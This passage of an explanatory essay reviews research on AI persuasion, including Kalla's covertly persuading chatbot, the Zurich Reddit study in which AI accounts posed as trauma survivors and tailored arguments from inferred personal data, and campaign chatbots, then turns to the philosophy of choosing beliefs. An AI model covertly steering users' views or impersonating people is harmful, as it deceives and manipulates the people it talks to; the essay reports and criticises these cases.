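The AI increased the share of people who gave anything by 6.0 percentage points and the average gift among those who gave by 12.9 pence, so most of its lead came from larger gifts. The increase in average gift is a less reliable measure of persuasion because the donors who talked with the AI probably include some people who would have given nothing to a canvasser, so the two groups of donors may not be alike.

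The experiment shows that the AI's advantage can extend to behaviour, but the behaviour was easy. People could give away at most £1, from a bonus they had only just received. A canvasser who wants someone to commit to a monthly payment or vote differently faces a harder task.

### Five to ten months later

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the persuadees again in September 2026, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Among the same 2,782 people, the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 2.4).

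The result weakens the suspicion that the AI persuaded people by sending long, rapid replies that gave them no time to think. Psychologists have found that opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner, so if the suspicion were right, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans' did. Instead, it kept at least as large a share of its initial size. The evidence is modest, though, because both effects had nearly disappeared by the follow-up, which the researchers had not registered in advance.

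Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. This may not matter much to a fundraiser, because the charity keeps the first gift. It matters more to a campaign that talks to a voter in spring and needs her vote in autumn. The campaign would have to reach her again shortly before the vote, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations strengthen the effect or only restore what has faded.

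### What the contests leave out

All these contests took place in text, where an AI's speed matters most. Human persuaders might do better in a courtroom or on a doorstep, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which video messages persuaded only slightly better than written ones. The researchers also barred human persuaders from pasting in text or starting to write before their partner had replied. These rules kept AI-written text out of the human conversations but slowed the humans down. A campaign volunteer who could paste in a prepared answer full of figures would close some of the gap in speed and perhaps some of the gap in persuasion.

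The human persuaders were strangers to their audience. A driver's friend or doctor may be able to change her mind about a congestion charge with a single message, because she already trusts them. The AI's lead over strangers is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with people the audience trusts.

The AI's advantage was significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, including groups defined by age and politics, but the people being persuaded were all paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation. Outside a paid survey, a persuader first has to get someone to listen, and Linch thinks current AIs are probably not more persuasive than professionals in that setting.

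## Field experiments and real-world use

Survey experiments mostly measure how arguments affect people who are paying attention and hear nobody argue the other side. Outside a survey, the driver might delete a text about the congestion charge because it came from an unknown number. If she did reply and came to support the charge, a neighbour or the rival campaign's chatbot might change her mind the next day.

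*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), an earlier paper from Chen's team, separates two steps: a voter has to receive a message before she can accept it. The effect on a whole electorate is then roughly

$$\text{effect on everyone} = \text{share who receive it} \times \text{average effect on those who do}$$

A conversation that raises support by 20 percentage points among the 2% of voters who take part would raise it by 0.4 points overall.

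People who do listen may still not act. David Rand, who worked on the election experiments, told the news agency AFP that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the United States, switched the party or candidate they said they would vote for. But he added that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes", according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI conversations got more people to sign real British petitions, but the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so a survey of attitudes would not have predicted the signatures. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. They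 preferred ChatGPT's advice to a human's, but neither changed how much they chose to give.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the user's existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and people in one of them then each had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

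Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as far. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla measured both effects in the same experiment, so a difference in participants or issues is unlikely to explain the gap.

The covert effect may well be zero. If the groups were equal in size and nobody dropped out, each had about 1,053 people. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups would then extend about 0.085 SD on either side of the estimate, though adjusting for people's first answers would narrow it. On these assumptions, the largest plausible covert effect is about 0.12 SD, a third of the effect of the open conversation.

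A small average effect can also come from a large effect on a few people. The chatbot argued only when the policy came up, and many people may go eight weeks without mentioning economic policy to a chatbot. Suppose it came up for one participant in ten and the chatbot influenced nobody else. The average effect on those people would be 0.034 ÷ 0.1 = 0.34 SD, almost the same as that of the open conversation. If it came up for everyone, the covert arguments must have been weak. If it rarely came up, a developer could increase the average effect by having the chatbot raise the topic.

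The open and covert approaches also differed in more than concealment. The open conversation was devoted to the policy, while the covert arguments had to fit into conversations about something else. The open conversation also came last, so it was probably fresher when people gave their answers, and persuasive effects fade over months. To find out how much concealment itself matters, a researcher could add a fourth group that has one full conversation about the policy with a chatbot that hides its aim.

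Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This conclusion is right if people take the survey figures as forecasts for the whole electorate. It is less convincing for people who start the conversation themselves, such as a voter who asks a chatbot how to vote. The result is also weak evidence about companion bots, which some people talk to every day about personal matters and which could bring up politics without seeming to change the subject. A user might also trust a companion more than a research chatbot.

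Even a 1-point effect could matter if it were real. Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. A developer that wanted to swing a referendum would push everyone in the same direction and could keep doing so for years.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

In an earlier attempt to measure AI persuasion outside a survey, the participants did not know they were in an experiment. For about four months from November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-controlled accounts that posted more than 1,700 comments on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI-written content, but the researchers told the moderators about the study only in March 2025, after it was over. The moderators told the users in April.

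The AI often posed as someone with a relevant life story, such as a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, the researchers used a second language model to guess the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the AI could tailor its argument. In one prompt, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

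The researchers reported in a draft paper that the AI's comments earned deltas, the forum's awards for changing a poster's view, three to six times as often as human comments did. About 18% of tailored comments earned one, compared with 17% of untailored comments and 9% of comments from a model trained to imitate the forum's successful comments. Tailoring made almost no difference, as in most of the survey experiments.

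The comparison with humans is much weaker than it sounds because the researchers randomly assigned posts to the three kinds of AI comment but none to a human control group. The human rate came from ordinary comments on the forum, which include one-line remarks and replies that arrive after the poster has lost interest. An AI that always writes a full answer to a recent post could beat that average without arguing better than a careful human. It could also invent whatever personal experience would help, while an honest commenter could use only their own. A delta records that a user said their view had changed, which may mean a complete reversal or a small concession.

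Researchers normally obtain informed consent, which means telling people what a study involves and what its risks are before they agree to take part. In the British experiments on 707 political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues obtained it from every participant, after reviews by an Oxford ethics committee, an MIT committee and a board at the UK AI Security Institute. Consent doesn't always require telling people everything at the start. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 people in virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot that took the opposite side. The experimenter didn't tell them until just before the third of four conversations that the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupil size. Afterwards, the researchers explained to everyone what they had held back. Unlike these participants, the Reddit users never agreed to be studied. They had come to talk with other people and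 had no chance to refuse or leave.

The Zurich researchers said that disclosure would have made their study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Disclosure would probably have got the comments removed, but later experiments suggest that the AI would still have persuaded people. Labeling messages as AI-written barely changed their effect, and believers in conspiracy theories still changed their minds when they knew the AI was trying to persuade them. The researchers could have asked the moderators to help recruit willing users. They could also have tested replies on outside raters, as OpenAI did with posts from the same forum, although this would have measured the raters' opinions rather than the posters'.

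The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. They objected to the false identities and the use of personal data. They also said the researchers had switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without consulting the ethics committee again. The committee had advised the researchers beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding.

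The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before such studies. At first it declined to block publication because it considered the risks minimal and the findings important. Reddit's chief legal officer condemned the experiment and said the company would make formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. Other scientists therefore never got a peer-reviewed account of the results. The researchers had also deceived users to make a comparison that could not have settled whether AI persuades better than people.

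### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, some campaigns used chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how one vendor, Convos.ai, sets them up. The campaign supplies its speeches, press releases and website, and the chatbot is supposed to discuss nothing else. The chatbot sends the first text, and the voter can answer or ignore it. Convos then scores each voter from 0, for someone who despises the candidate, to 100, for someone eager to work for the campaign. Campaigns can read the full transcripts. Most states don't require campaigns to tell voters they are texting with an AI.

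Vector Political, a Democratic consultancy, says it sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 texts. It also says 10% to 20% of the people who reply keep talking for at least an hour. The firm sells this service, and its figures don't show whether the conversations changed any votes.

Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, reported that about 400 of his campaign's 23,000 texts, or 1.7%, led to a conversation. If each had been as effective as Kalla's open conversation, which raised agreement by 21 percentage points, the campaign would have gained about 84 supporters. This estimate is probably too high, because opinions of a candidate may be harder to shift than opinions of a policy, and some of the people who replied may already have liked Parsi.

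Vector's method may not be the most persuasive, either. The firm says it trained its AI in deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, deep canvassing did worse than a plain instruction to persuade. But those participants had agreed to take part, and a voter who gets an unexpected text may be more willing to answer a good listener than a list of facts.

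Campaigns may get more from these chatbots by learning about voters than by persuading them. Parsi used the scores to find people who strongly disagreed with him, and phoned many of them himself. CBS News also reports Vector's account of a woman who, after 30 to 45 minutes, told the chatbot about coming to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never told anyone before. She knew she was texting with a "digital assistant", but may not have realised that people at the firm could read her messages, as one of its partners was doing at the time.

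A campaign does not have to get voters' attention if they put their questions to a chatbot they already use. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* reports that candidates have begun trying to influence the answers by improving what chatbots can find about them on websites such as Wikipedia and Reddit. One candidate for a transit board in the Denver area found that chatbots did not recognise the office he was running for, so he created profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an online election guide, to get the race listed. Creating these profiles was hardly manipulation, but a campaign could spread misleading claims the same way, and voters would receive them from a source that seems to have no stake in the election.

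The answers may also depend on what the chatbot remembers about the user. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Center for Information Technology Policy, Princeton University, 2026) describes a test of this. In the last four days before the vote, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same questions from their own accounts, twice with the memory feature on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side). Repeating each question helps to separate the effect of memory from the normal variation between answers to the same question. The test measures the slant of the answers, and a further experiment would have to show whether that slant changes users' votes.

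Far more money went into AI-generated adverts. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project identified nearly 300 of them, with over $187 million spent on promotion, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. Republicans sponsored most of them, but the Democrats won a landslide. One advert showed James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon, but he won. The adverts may still have had an effect, because he might have won by more without them. They were also videos that voters could not argue with, so their apparent failure is weak evidence about AI conversations.

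### Whether undetected effects exist

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the persuasion found in studies has not carried over to the real world. Frontier models have outperformed champion debaters and professional canvassers, and every campaign and intelligence agency can use them. Tadepalli reasons that if the laboratory results applied elsewhere, their effects should be visible by now, but he finds no evidence of them.

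Simon thinks that making a persuasive argument is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still. The cost of reaching people also limits how much a campaign can save by using AI. He cites an estimate by Chen's team that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That would be a useful saving, but it is still far more than the near-zero cost of running one more conversation. The estimate may be out of date, since the team found in its 2025 paper that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a short campaign advert, but later found that newer models outperformed adverts. Better arguments would reduce the cost per persuaded voter, but they would not increase the share of people who respond to a campaign's texts.

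The usual reply to Tadepalli is that a failure to detect an effect is weak evidence when nobody can measure it. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so it would probably miss a 1-point effect of AI texts. Even if the polls moved, analysts would struggle to separate the effect of the texts from the effects of everything else that happened that week. Suppose someone thinks such an effect is as likely as not, and that if it exists, there is a one-in-ten chance of anyone noticing it. Hearing that nobody has noticed should lower their estimate only from 50% to about 47%. Covert operations are even harder to assess. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted by CNA, notes that some attempts to influence the midterms may have gone unnoticed, and that people who were targeted have reasons to keep quiet.

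This reply has limits, because it could explain away any failure to find an effect. Pollsters would probably notice if chatbots were moving large parts of the electorate by the 10 or 20 points seen in surveys, or if only one campaign in a close race had a tool that worked this well. Known operations have also struggled to find an audience. CNA reports that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles. The evidence therefore counts against very large effects on whole electorates, but much less against effects of a point or two, or large effects on small groups.

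Kalla's experiment is better evidence than the lack of news reports, because it had a control group and could have detected a moderate effect. Campaigns could run similar tests by randomly choosing which voters receive a text, then surveying both groups and checking public records of who voted. Chatbot developers could measure far smaller effects by varying the political answers they give to millions of users, but doing this without the users' consent would repeat the Zurich experiment on a much larger scale.

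## Whether people can choose what they believe

Experiments can show how many people change their minds after hearing an argument, but not whether they had a choice. The driver who checked the bus times and found no mistake now believes that a congestion charge would speed up the buses. Could she have decided not to believe it? The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1641 that when someone proves a thing by valid arguments, "we believe it whether we want to or not". He was replying to René Descartes, who held that people can often give or withhold their assent at will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024), most philosophers now think people lack this direct control, though they disagree about why.

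Doxastic involuntarism holds that people cannot choose any of their beliefs. Its opponents, the voluntarists, need only one case of a chosen belief to refute it, so they can accept that most beliefs are not chosen.

### Believing at will and getting oneself to believe

To believe something at will is to believe it just by deciding to, as most people can picture a pine tree. Almost everyone agrees that people can influence their beliefs indirectly. Blaise Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God, but couldn't, to attend mass and take holy water. If the driver reads only a motoring magazine for a year, her opinion of the charge may change too. Harvard University's *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a set of course notes, compares this indirect control to blushing. People can't blush at will, but they can make themselves blush by walking into an embarrassing situation.

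Belief also differs from acceptance, which means treating something as true for some purpose. A juror who privately thinks the defendant is guilty can still reason from the presumption of innocence, and can start doing so as soon as the judge tells her to. The driver could likewise set money aside for the charge while doubting that the city will ever introduce it. People can choose what to accept, so anyone who offers an example of a chosen belief has to show that it isn't a case of acceptance.

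The difference between direct and indirect control over belief once mattered in politics. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a ruler should not punish people for their religious beliefs, partly because people can't change those beliefs on command. But a ruler can force people to attend church, and if Pascal was right, some of them may eventually come to believe. Locke's point is therefore a much stronger objection to ordering people to believe something than to controlling what they hear.

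### Williams's argument from the nature of belief

David Hume observed that people can imagine a man's head on a horse's body but cannot believe that such an animal ever existed. "Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception" interprets Hume as treating this as a fact about how human minds happen to work, like people's inability to control their hiccups. The British philosopher Bernard Williams made the stronger claim, in "Deciding to Believe" (1973), that no creature could believe at will, because a state it could adopt that way would not be a belief.

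Williams starts from the idea that beliefs aim at truth. To believe that it is raining is to believe that "it is raining" is true, which is why "I believe it's raining, but it isn't" sounds absurd. By contrast, a person can imagine that it is raining without taking it to be true. Philosophers who accept that beliefs aim at truth disagree about what this aim is. As *Why Can't We Believe What We Want* explains, some think it is the person's own intention to believe only what is true, while others attribute it to mental processes below the level of conscious intention.

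The notes from Harvard University find two arguments in Williams's text. One concerns the moment before a person forms the belief:

1. If people can believe at will, then in some situation a person can choose to believe something whether or not it is true.
2. Whatever people can choose to do, they can choose while fully aware of what they are doing.
3. Nobody who is fully aware of what they are doing can choose to believe something whether or not it is true.
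4. Therefore, nobody can believe at will.

Suppose a man wants to believe that his late father was proud of him. He has no evidence that this is true, and he knows he would adopt the idea just as readily if it were false. Williams would doubt that the man could seriously regard the idea as a belief. The man might only be resolving to talk and act as if his father had been proud.

This argument is weak because "whether or not it is true" can describe either the choice or the belief. If the man took a pill that convinced him, he would be taking it for comfort, without regard to the truth. But he might still give up the resulting belief in response to evidence, such as his father's diary. Premise 1 is plausible if the phrase describes the choice, and premise 3 if it describes the belief, but the argument works only if the phrase means the same thing in both.

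Williams's other argument concerns what the person can think afterwards:

1. If people can believe at will, they must be able to know that they can.
2. To know this, a person must be able to recognise a belief they still hold as one that they acquired at will.
3. Anyone who acquires a belief at will acquires it whether or not it is true.
4. Nobody can recognise a belief of their own as one that they acquired, and still hold, whether or not it is true.
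5. Therefore, nobody can believe at will.

The words "and still hold" matter. A woman may remember that she first believed Canberra was the capital of Australia because she liked the name, and still believe it because she has since looked at an atlas. But it seems impossible for her to keep believing it while thinking that her only basis for it is the sound of the name.

Barbara Winters objected in 1979 that people might be able to believe at will without realising it. They would then never have to regard the belief as baseless, so the contradiction that Williams describes would not arise. She defended a more modest claim, that people cannot think they hold a belief while also thinking that how they got it and why they keep it have nothing to do with whether it is true. Her claim still allows that someone could acquire a belief at will and then misremember how they got it.

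In a 1990 article, Jonathan Bennett imagined the Credamites, people who can occasionally will themselves to believe something for which they have some but not conclusive evidence. They immediately forget how they acquired the belief. If a Credamite has willed herself to believe that her brother will recover from an illness, she will sincerely cite the evidence she has and never suspect that she chose her belief.

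A defender of Williams could reply that a Credamite can't know she has this power, since she never catches herself using it. But she could learn about it by watching other Credamites. Similarly, people know that they forget things, although nobody can name a fact they have currently forgotten. The comparison is imperfect, because people forget by accident and normally know what they are doing when they act. But the Credamite does know what she is doing at the time, and forgets it only afterwards.

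Bennett still held that humans, unlike Credamites, can't believe at will, though he was dissatisfied with his own attempts to explain why. His example makes it hard to maintain that no creature could believe at will, but it doesn't show that humans can. Winters's narrower claim is compatible with the example, because Credamites forget that they chose their beliefs.

### Alston's appeal to experience

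In 1988 the American philosopher William Alston argued that human beings lack the power to believe at will, whether or not the concept of belief rules it out. He asked readers to try to believe that the United States is still a British colony, and to suppose that someone had offered them $500,000,000 to do it. The offer rules out the explanation that people could believe it but don't want to. Alston found that he couldn't believe it, and he doubted that anyone else could. He thought that deciding had no more effect on belief than on the secretion of gastric juices.

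Alston also considered weaker kinds of control. The table lists his four grades of control, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, and his conclusion about each.

| Grade of control | Example | Do people have it over their beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic control, by deciding alone | Picturing a pink elephant | No |
| Immediate control, by a single act that needs the world's cooperation | Turning on a light | No |
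| Long-range control, by a project with a definite goal | Learning an instrument | Not reliably |
| Indirect influence | Spending time with relatives whose politics differ from one's own | Yes |

Richard Feldman found an exception to the claim that people lack immediate control over their beliefs. People can make themselves believe that their office lights are off by turning them off. This method works only for beliefs about things a person can quickly change, so the driver could not use it to form a belief about next year's traffic.

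Alston aimed to criticise the idea that people have duties to believe what their evidence supports. If people can have a duty only to do what they are able to do, such duties require control over belief. He thought people's indirect influence over their beliefs was too weak to support these duties.

Alston's argument relies on introspection, and people have reported different things from it. Robert Holcot, a fourteenth-century English friar, thought everyone could tell from experience that an act of will cannot settle an open question. Descartes thought experience showed that people can withhold assent from anything that isn't completely certain. Alston's example is also extreme, because everyone has overwhelming evidence that the United States is independent. For less obvious propositions, he replied that people who seem to choose a belief either had no real alternative or have only accepted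 the proposition as a basis for action. He may be right, but his reply needs support from actual cases.

### When the evidence leaves a question open

Voluntarism is most plausible when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. The philosopher W. K. Clifford claimed in 1877 that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. William James replied in "The Will to Believe" (1896) that such a belief is sometimes a risk worth taking. He had in mind important questions that evidence can't decide and a person can't avoid answering, such as whether to have religious faith. He also pointed out that some beliefs help make themselves true. Someone who trusts that a new acquaintance likes him will probably be friendlier, and so more likeable, than someone who waits for proof.

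Oya (2018), in *W. K. Clifford and William James on Doxastic Norms*, observes that both sides of the debate between Clifford and James assume people can at least sometimes decide what to believe. If people can't, he argues, there are no rules about forming beliefs for the two to disagree about. He seems to conclude this too quickly, since there could still be rules about gathering evidence, although those would be rules about action.

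Carl Ginet offered more ordinary cases in 2001. A woman fifty miles into a road trip wonders whether she locked the front door, decides to believe that she did, and drives on. A poker player decides to believe that her opponent is bluffing. In each case the evidence somewhat favours the belief but does not compel it. Rosell (2009), in *A New Rejection of Doxastic Voluntarism*, explains such cases as acceptance. On his view, people who recognise that their evidence shows something to be true believe it immediately, so they have no chance to decide whether to believe it. The traveller may only have decided to stop worrying and act as if the door were locked. The poker player looks even more like someone choosing how to act, since she has to call or fold.

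In *Voluntary Belief on a Reasonable Basis*, Nickel (2010) defends a version of Ginet's position in which practical motives play no part. He argues that a person with adequate but inconclusive evidence can either form the belief or suspend judgement, and that her choice may express her character. A cautious person and a trusting one could hear the same testimony and reasonably respond in different ways.

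Blake Roeber gives the example of walking towards a distant road sign. At first the sign is a blur, and you should have no belief about what it says. From two feet away, you should believe that it says "Exit 15". He argues that somewhere in between, your evidence supports believing and withholding belief equally well, and that you can do either.

But people can't always choose what to believe, even when the evidence leaves a question open. Feldman lives in Rochester, New York, where he says it snows about half the time in winter. Sitting indoors, he can't get himself to believe that it is snowing, or that it isn't, because his evidence is evenly balanced and gives him no reason to believe either. Voluntarists should therefore claim that people can choose only when the evidence is strong enough to permit belief but weak enough to permit doubt. Even then, it is hard to tell whether a person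 chose her belief or some small consideration swayed her without her noticing.

Rik Peels avoids this difficulty with an invented case in which a belief makes itself true. A scientist with a perfect mind-reading machine promises you $10 if, within a minute, you come to believe that you will receive $10. If you believe that you won't, you get nothing. Either belief would be true once you held it, so you can't choose between them by asking which is true, and you are free to choose the profitable one. Williams's argument doesn't rule this out, because you aren't forming a belief without regard to its truth. If Peels is right, strict involuntarism is false, but cases like this are too rare to give people much freedom over what they believe.

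Brian Weatherson argues that people exercise choice in a more common way, by raising or dismissing doubts. A student sees a juice carton in the fridge and believes there is juice in it, although his housemates often put back empty cartons. He could have considered that possibility and suspended judgement. The driver could likewise ask whether the city in the bus figures is much like her own. Many philosophers would call this indirect control, since she chooses to think about the question, not what to conclude. Still, she could use it while reading an argument, without waiting a year for a magazine to influence her.

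### Whether action is any freer

Matthias Steup argues that people can believe freely, just as they can act freely. He relies on compatibilism, the view that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Compatibilists think an action is free when it comes about in the right way, for example through a process that responds to the person's reasons and without anything impeding her. Steup argues that most beliefs meet the same conditions. A juror who weighs the testimony and concludes that the defendant is guilty reaches her verdict in much the same way as she decides where to go on holiday. If compatibilism is true, he says, the verdict and the holiday decision are both free, even if she could not have concluded otherwise.

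Sharon Ryan replies to Alston's example of being offered money to believe an obvious falsehood. She imagines driving past a mother and child. She couldn't bring herself to run them over, even for a million dollars, yet she decides freely not to. Being unable to believe the falsehood for money would then not show that belief is unfree.

But payment can get people to perform ordinary actions, though not to hold ordinary beliefs. Most people would raise an arm for £10, while nobody could believe for £10 that the number of cars registered in their city is even. They can't because the money isn't a reason to think the number is even, not because the idea horrifies them or strong evidence contradicts it.

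Actions respond to practical reasons, such as rewards, and beliefs respond to evidence. Steup can accept this difference and deny that it matters. He calls it "chauvinism" to say that only a response to practical reasons can be free. His opponents think people mean this difference when they say they can choose their actions but not their beliefs. Both sides could agree on every fact about how the juror reached her verdict and still disagree about whether to call it voluntary.

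### Control by making up one's mind

Some philosophers accept that belief is involuntary but look for a different kind of control over it. Pamela Hieronymi argues that to believe something is to have settled for oneself whether it is true. People exercise *evaluative control* when they change a belief by answering that question again, as the driver does when she looks at new bus figures. They exercise *managerial control* when they act on their own minds from outside, as they might rearrange a room. Pascal's churchgoer does this, as would anyone who took a pill to forget an embarrassing fact.

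Hieronymi uses this distinction to argue against believing at will. She separates reasons that bear on whether something is true from reasons that bear on whether it would be good to believe it. Someone who believes that the United States is a colony has answered the question "Is it a colony?" Alston's $500,000,000 is an excellent reason of the second kind, but it has no bearing on that question. Believing at will would mean answering it for reasons that one doesn't consider relevant to the answer. The Credamites' forgetfulness doesn't remove this difficulty, which arises when they form the belief, whatever they remember afterwards.

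Kieran Setiya objected that the same reasoning would make it impossible to voluntarily form an intention to acquire a belief. Hieronymi accepted this consequence, which seems less strange given that intentions in general seem hard to form just to get a reward. In a puzzle devised by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. You will get the money whether or not you drink. Since you know you'll have no reason to drink after midnight, it is hard to form the intention, however much you want the money.

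Conor McHugh builds on this likeness between belief and intention. He holds that beliefs are free in the way that intentions are, because people can revise them in response to reasons, though he denies that beliefs are voluntary in the way that actions are. Because a woman who intends to visit her sister can reconsider if she learns that her sister is away, few people would call her unfree just because she couldn't have formed that intention for a bribe. McHugh also leaves some room for choice, since he thinks that considerations other than evidence can move people to believe something when the evidence allows the belief without compelling it.

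Philip Pettit and Michael Smith approach the same idea through conversation in "Freedom in Belief and Desire" (1996). When two people argue about whether the charge would work, each assumes that there are things the other ought to believe given the evidence, and that the other can recognise this and change her mind. Without that assumption, offering reasons would be pointless, and each would treat the other as someone to calm down or work around. Pettit and Smith argue that people who make this assumption already regard one another as free and responsible believers, and they say the same about desires. Others can fairly criticise a person who ignores good evidence through laziness, because she had the capacity to do better, but someone with a paranoid delusion may lack that capacity.

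Responding to evidence may not be enough for freedom, since a thermometer also responds to temperature. The usual answer is that a believer, unlike a thermometer, can recognise a reason as a reason and ask whether it is a good one. Peels raises a more serious objection against compatibilists such as Steup. He doubts that anyone would hold a person responsible for her beliefs if they responded perfectly to her evidence but she had no influence over what evidence she gathered or how carefully she thought.

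### What people think about choosing beliefs

Philosophers on both sides of this question have claimed that ordinary people agree with them. In *Folk Attributions of Control and Intentionality Over Mental States*, Cusimano and Goodwin (2017) asked 143 students to rate, from 1 to 7, how much control people have over various mental states and actions. Beliefs averaged 4.5, below intentional acts such as eating (6.0) but above emotions (3.7) and uncontrolled reactions such as sneezing (2.5).

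*Choosing and Refusing* (Turri, Rose and Buckwalter, 2018) reports seven experiments testing the claim that the idea of a chosen belief makes no sense. In one, a governor tells his staff that anyone who wants to keep working for him must believe that a bill will pass, and his chief of staff thinks, "I choose to believe that the bill will pass." Readers agreed that she could choose to believe it, averaging 5.6 out of 7. Other readers saw versions about nine other mental states, such as wanting the bill to pass, and none scored higher than belief. But readers were close to neutral on whether she now believed it because of her choice.

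In another experiment, people read about Malcolm, who checks a weather forecast while planning a party. When the forecast gave a 5% chance of rain and Malcolm said he chose to believe it would rain, readers mostly agreed that he believed it would (5.6). When the forecast gave a 95% chance and he refused to believe it would rain, they mostly disagreed that he believed it would (2.5). His stated choice affected their answers far more than the forecast did. Readers were less sure that he could refuse to believe it was raining when he saw what looked like raindrops at the window, which fits the common view that people have little choice about believing what they perceive.

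Turri and colleagues conclude that voluntary belief is conceptually possible and probably real. The second conclusion is doubtful. Even if most people thought that anyone could stop hiccups by deciding to, it would not follow that anyone can. Even the first conclusion depends on readers noticing any contradiction in the idea of voluntary belief, and people often miss contradictions. Someone who has never seen the proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers may find nothing wrong with the idea of a largest one. Readers may also have taken Malcolm to be reporting a belief rather than creating one, since "I refuse to believe it" is a common way of expressing an opinion one already has.

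In *Are we pre-theoretically committed to doxastic voluntarism?*, Nottelmann, Booth and Lomholt (2023) found that people call a belief "chosen" even when the person acquired it by plainly indirect means. A reader who says that Malcolm chose his belief may therefore disagree with Alston only about the word "chose". Nottelmann and colleagues argue that surveys of people who don't yet have the concept of direct control can't settle a debate about it.

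These stories are also always about other people. In seven studies, Cusimano and Goodwin (2020), in *People Judge Others to Have More Voluntary Control Over Beliefs*, found that people think others have more ability to change their beliefs than they themselves do. This was true whether the other person was a stranger or someone close to them, and whether or not that person agreed with them. When judging others, people tended to rely on general ideas such as "Anyone can choose to believe anything", according to PsyPost's *People judge others to be more able to change their beliefs* (2020). When people consider their own beliefs, they can presumably see the evidence that keeps them from changing their minds. Cusimano told PsyPost that the feeling of having little control is probably closer to the truth, but that psychologists haven't settled the question.

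*Psychological Freedom, Rationality, and the Naive Theory of Reasoning* (Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues, 2024) reports later experiments on how people think beliefs change. The 570 participants each read one of four similar stories. In one, a ship's captain believes that a storm is coming and wishes he didn't, then hears a forecast of clear weather from a station that he knows to be either reliable or unreliable. Participants rated how easily the character could adopt the belief he wanted, from 1 (extremely difficult) to 7 (extremely easy). If he thought about the question, they rated it 4.3 with strong evidence for that belief and 3.4 with weak evidence. If he forgot or ignored strong evidence, they rated it 2.6.

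Cusimano and colleagues conclude that people think a person can start reasoning but cannot override it. The captain can decide to think about the weather, but his evidence then determines what he concludes. This view is much closer to Hieronymi's and McHugh's than to Descartes's. The finding is evidence about how people understand one another, and so about when they are likely to blame someone for a belief. To find out whether anyone can believe at will, researchers would have to test people's actual attempts and find some way to distinguish a new belief from a sincere effort to act as if one had it.

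### Choice and responsiveness to reasons

This debate involves two ideas of freedom. Under the first, a person believes freely only if she could have chosen to believe something else. Under the second, she believes freely if she has *reasons-responsiveness*, the capacity to recognise reasons for and against a belief and to revise it accordingly. A pupil who follows the proof that 17 is prime cannot choose whether to believe the conclusion, but her belief responds to reasons. A Credamite who wills herself to believe that her brother will recover chooses her belief, and in doing so goes beyond what her evidence requires.

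The driver's belief that the charge speeds up buses was responsive to the evidence if she would have rejected the claim had the figures shown slower buses. If she would have believed it anyway because all her friends do, her belief was not responsive, however carefully she thought she was checking. She may find this hard to judge, since she saw only one set of figures.

Responsiveness to reasons is a more plausible standard of freedom than choice for the moment when the driver reaches a conclusion. If freedom of belief were only a matter of choice, good evidence would reduce it, and she would have been freest when she knew nothing about buses. Choice still matters before then, when she decides whether to look up the timetable, whom to ask and when to stop looking. A persuader could interfere with her reasoning or with these earlier choices, for instance by leaving her reasoning intact but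 controlling all the information she has.

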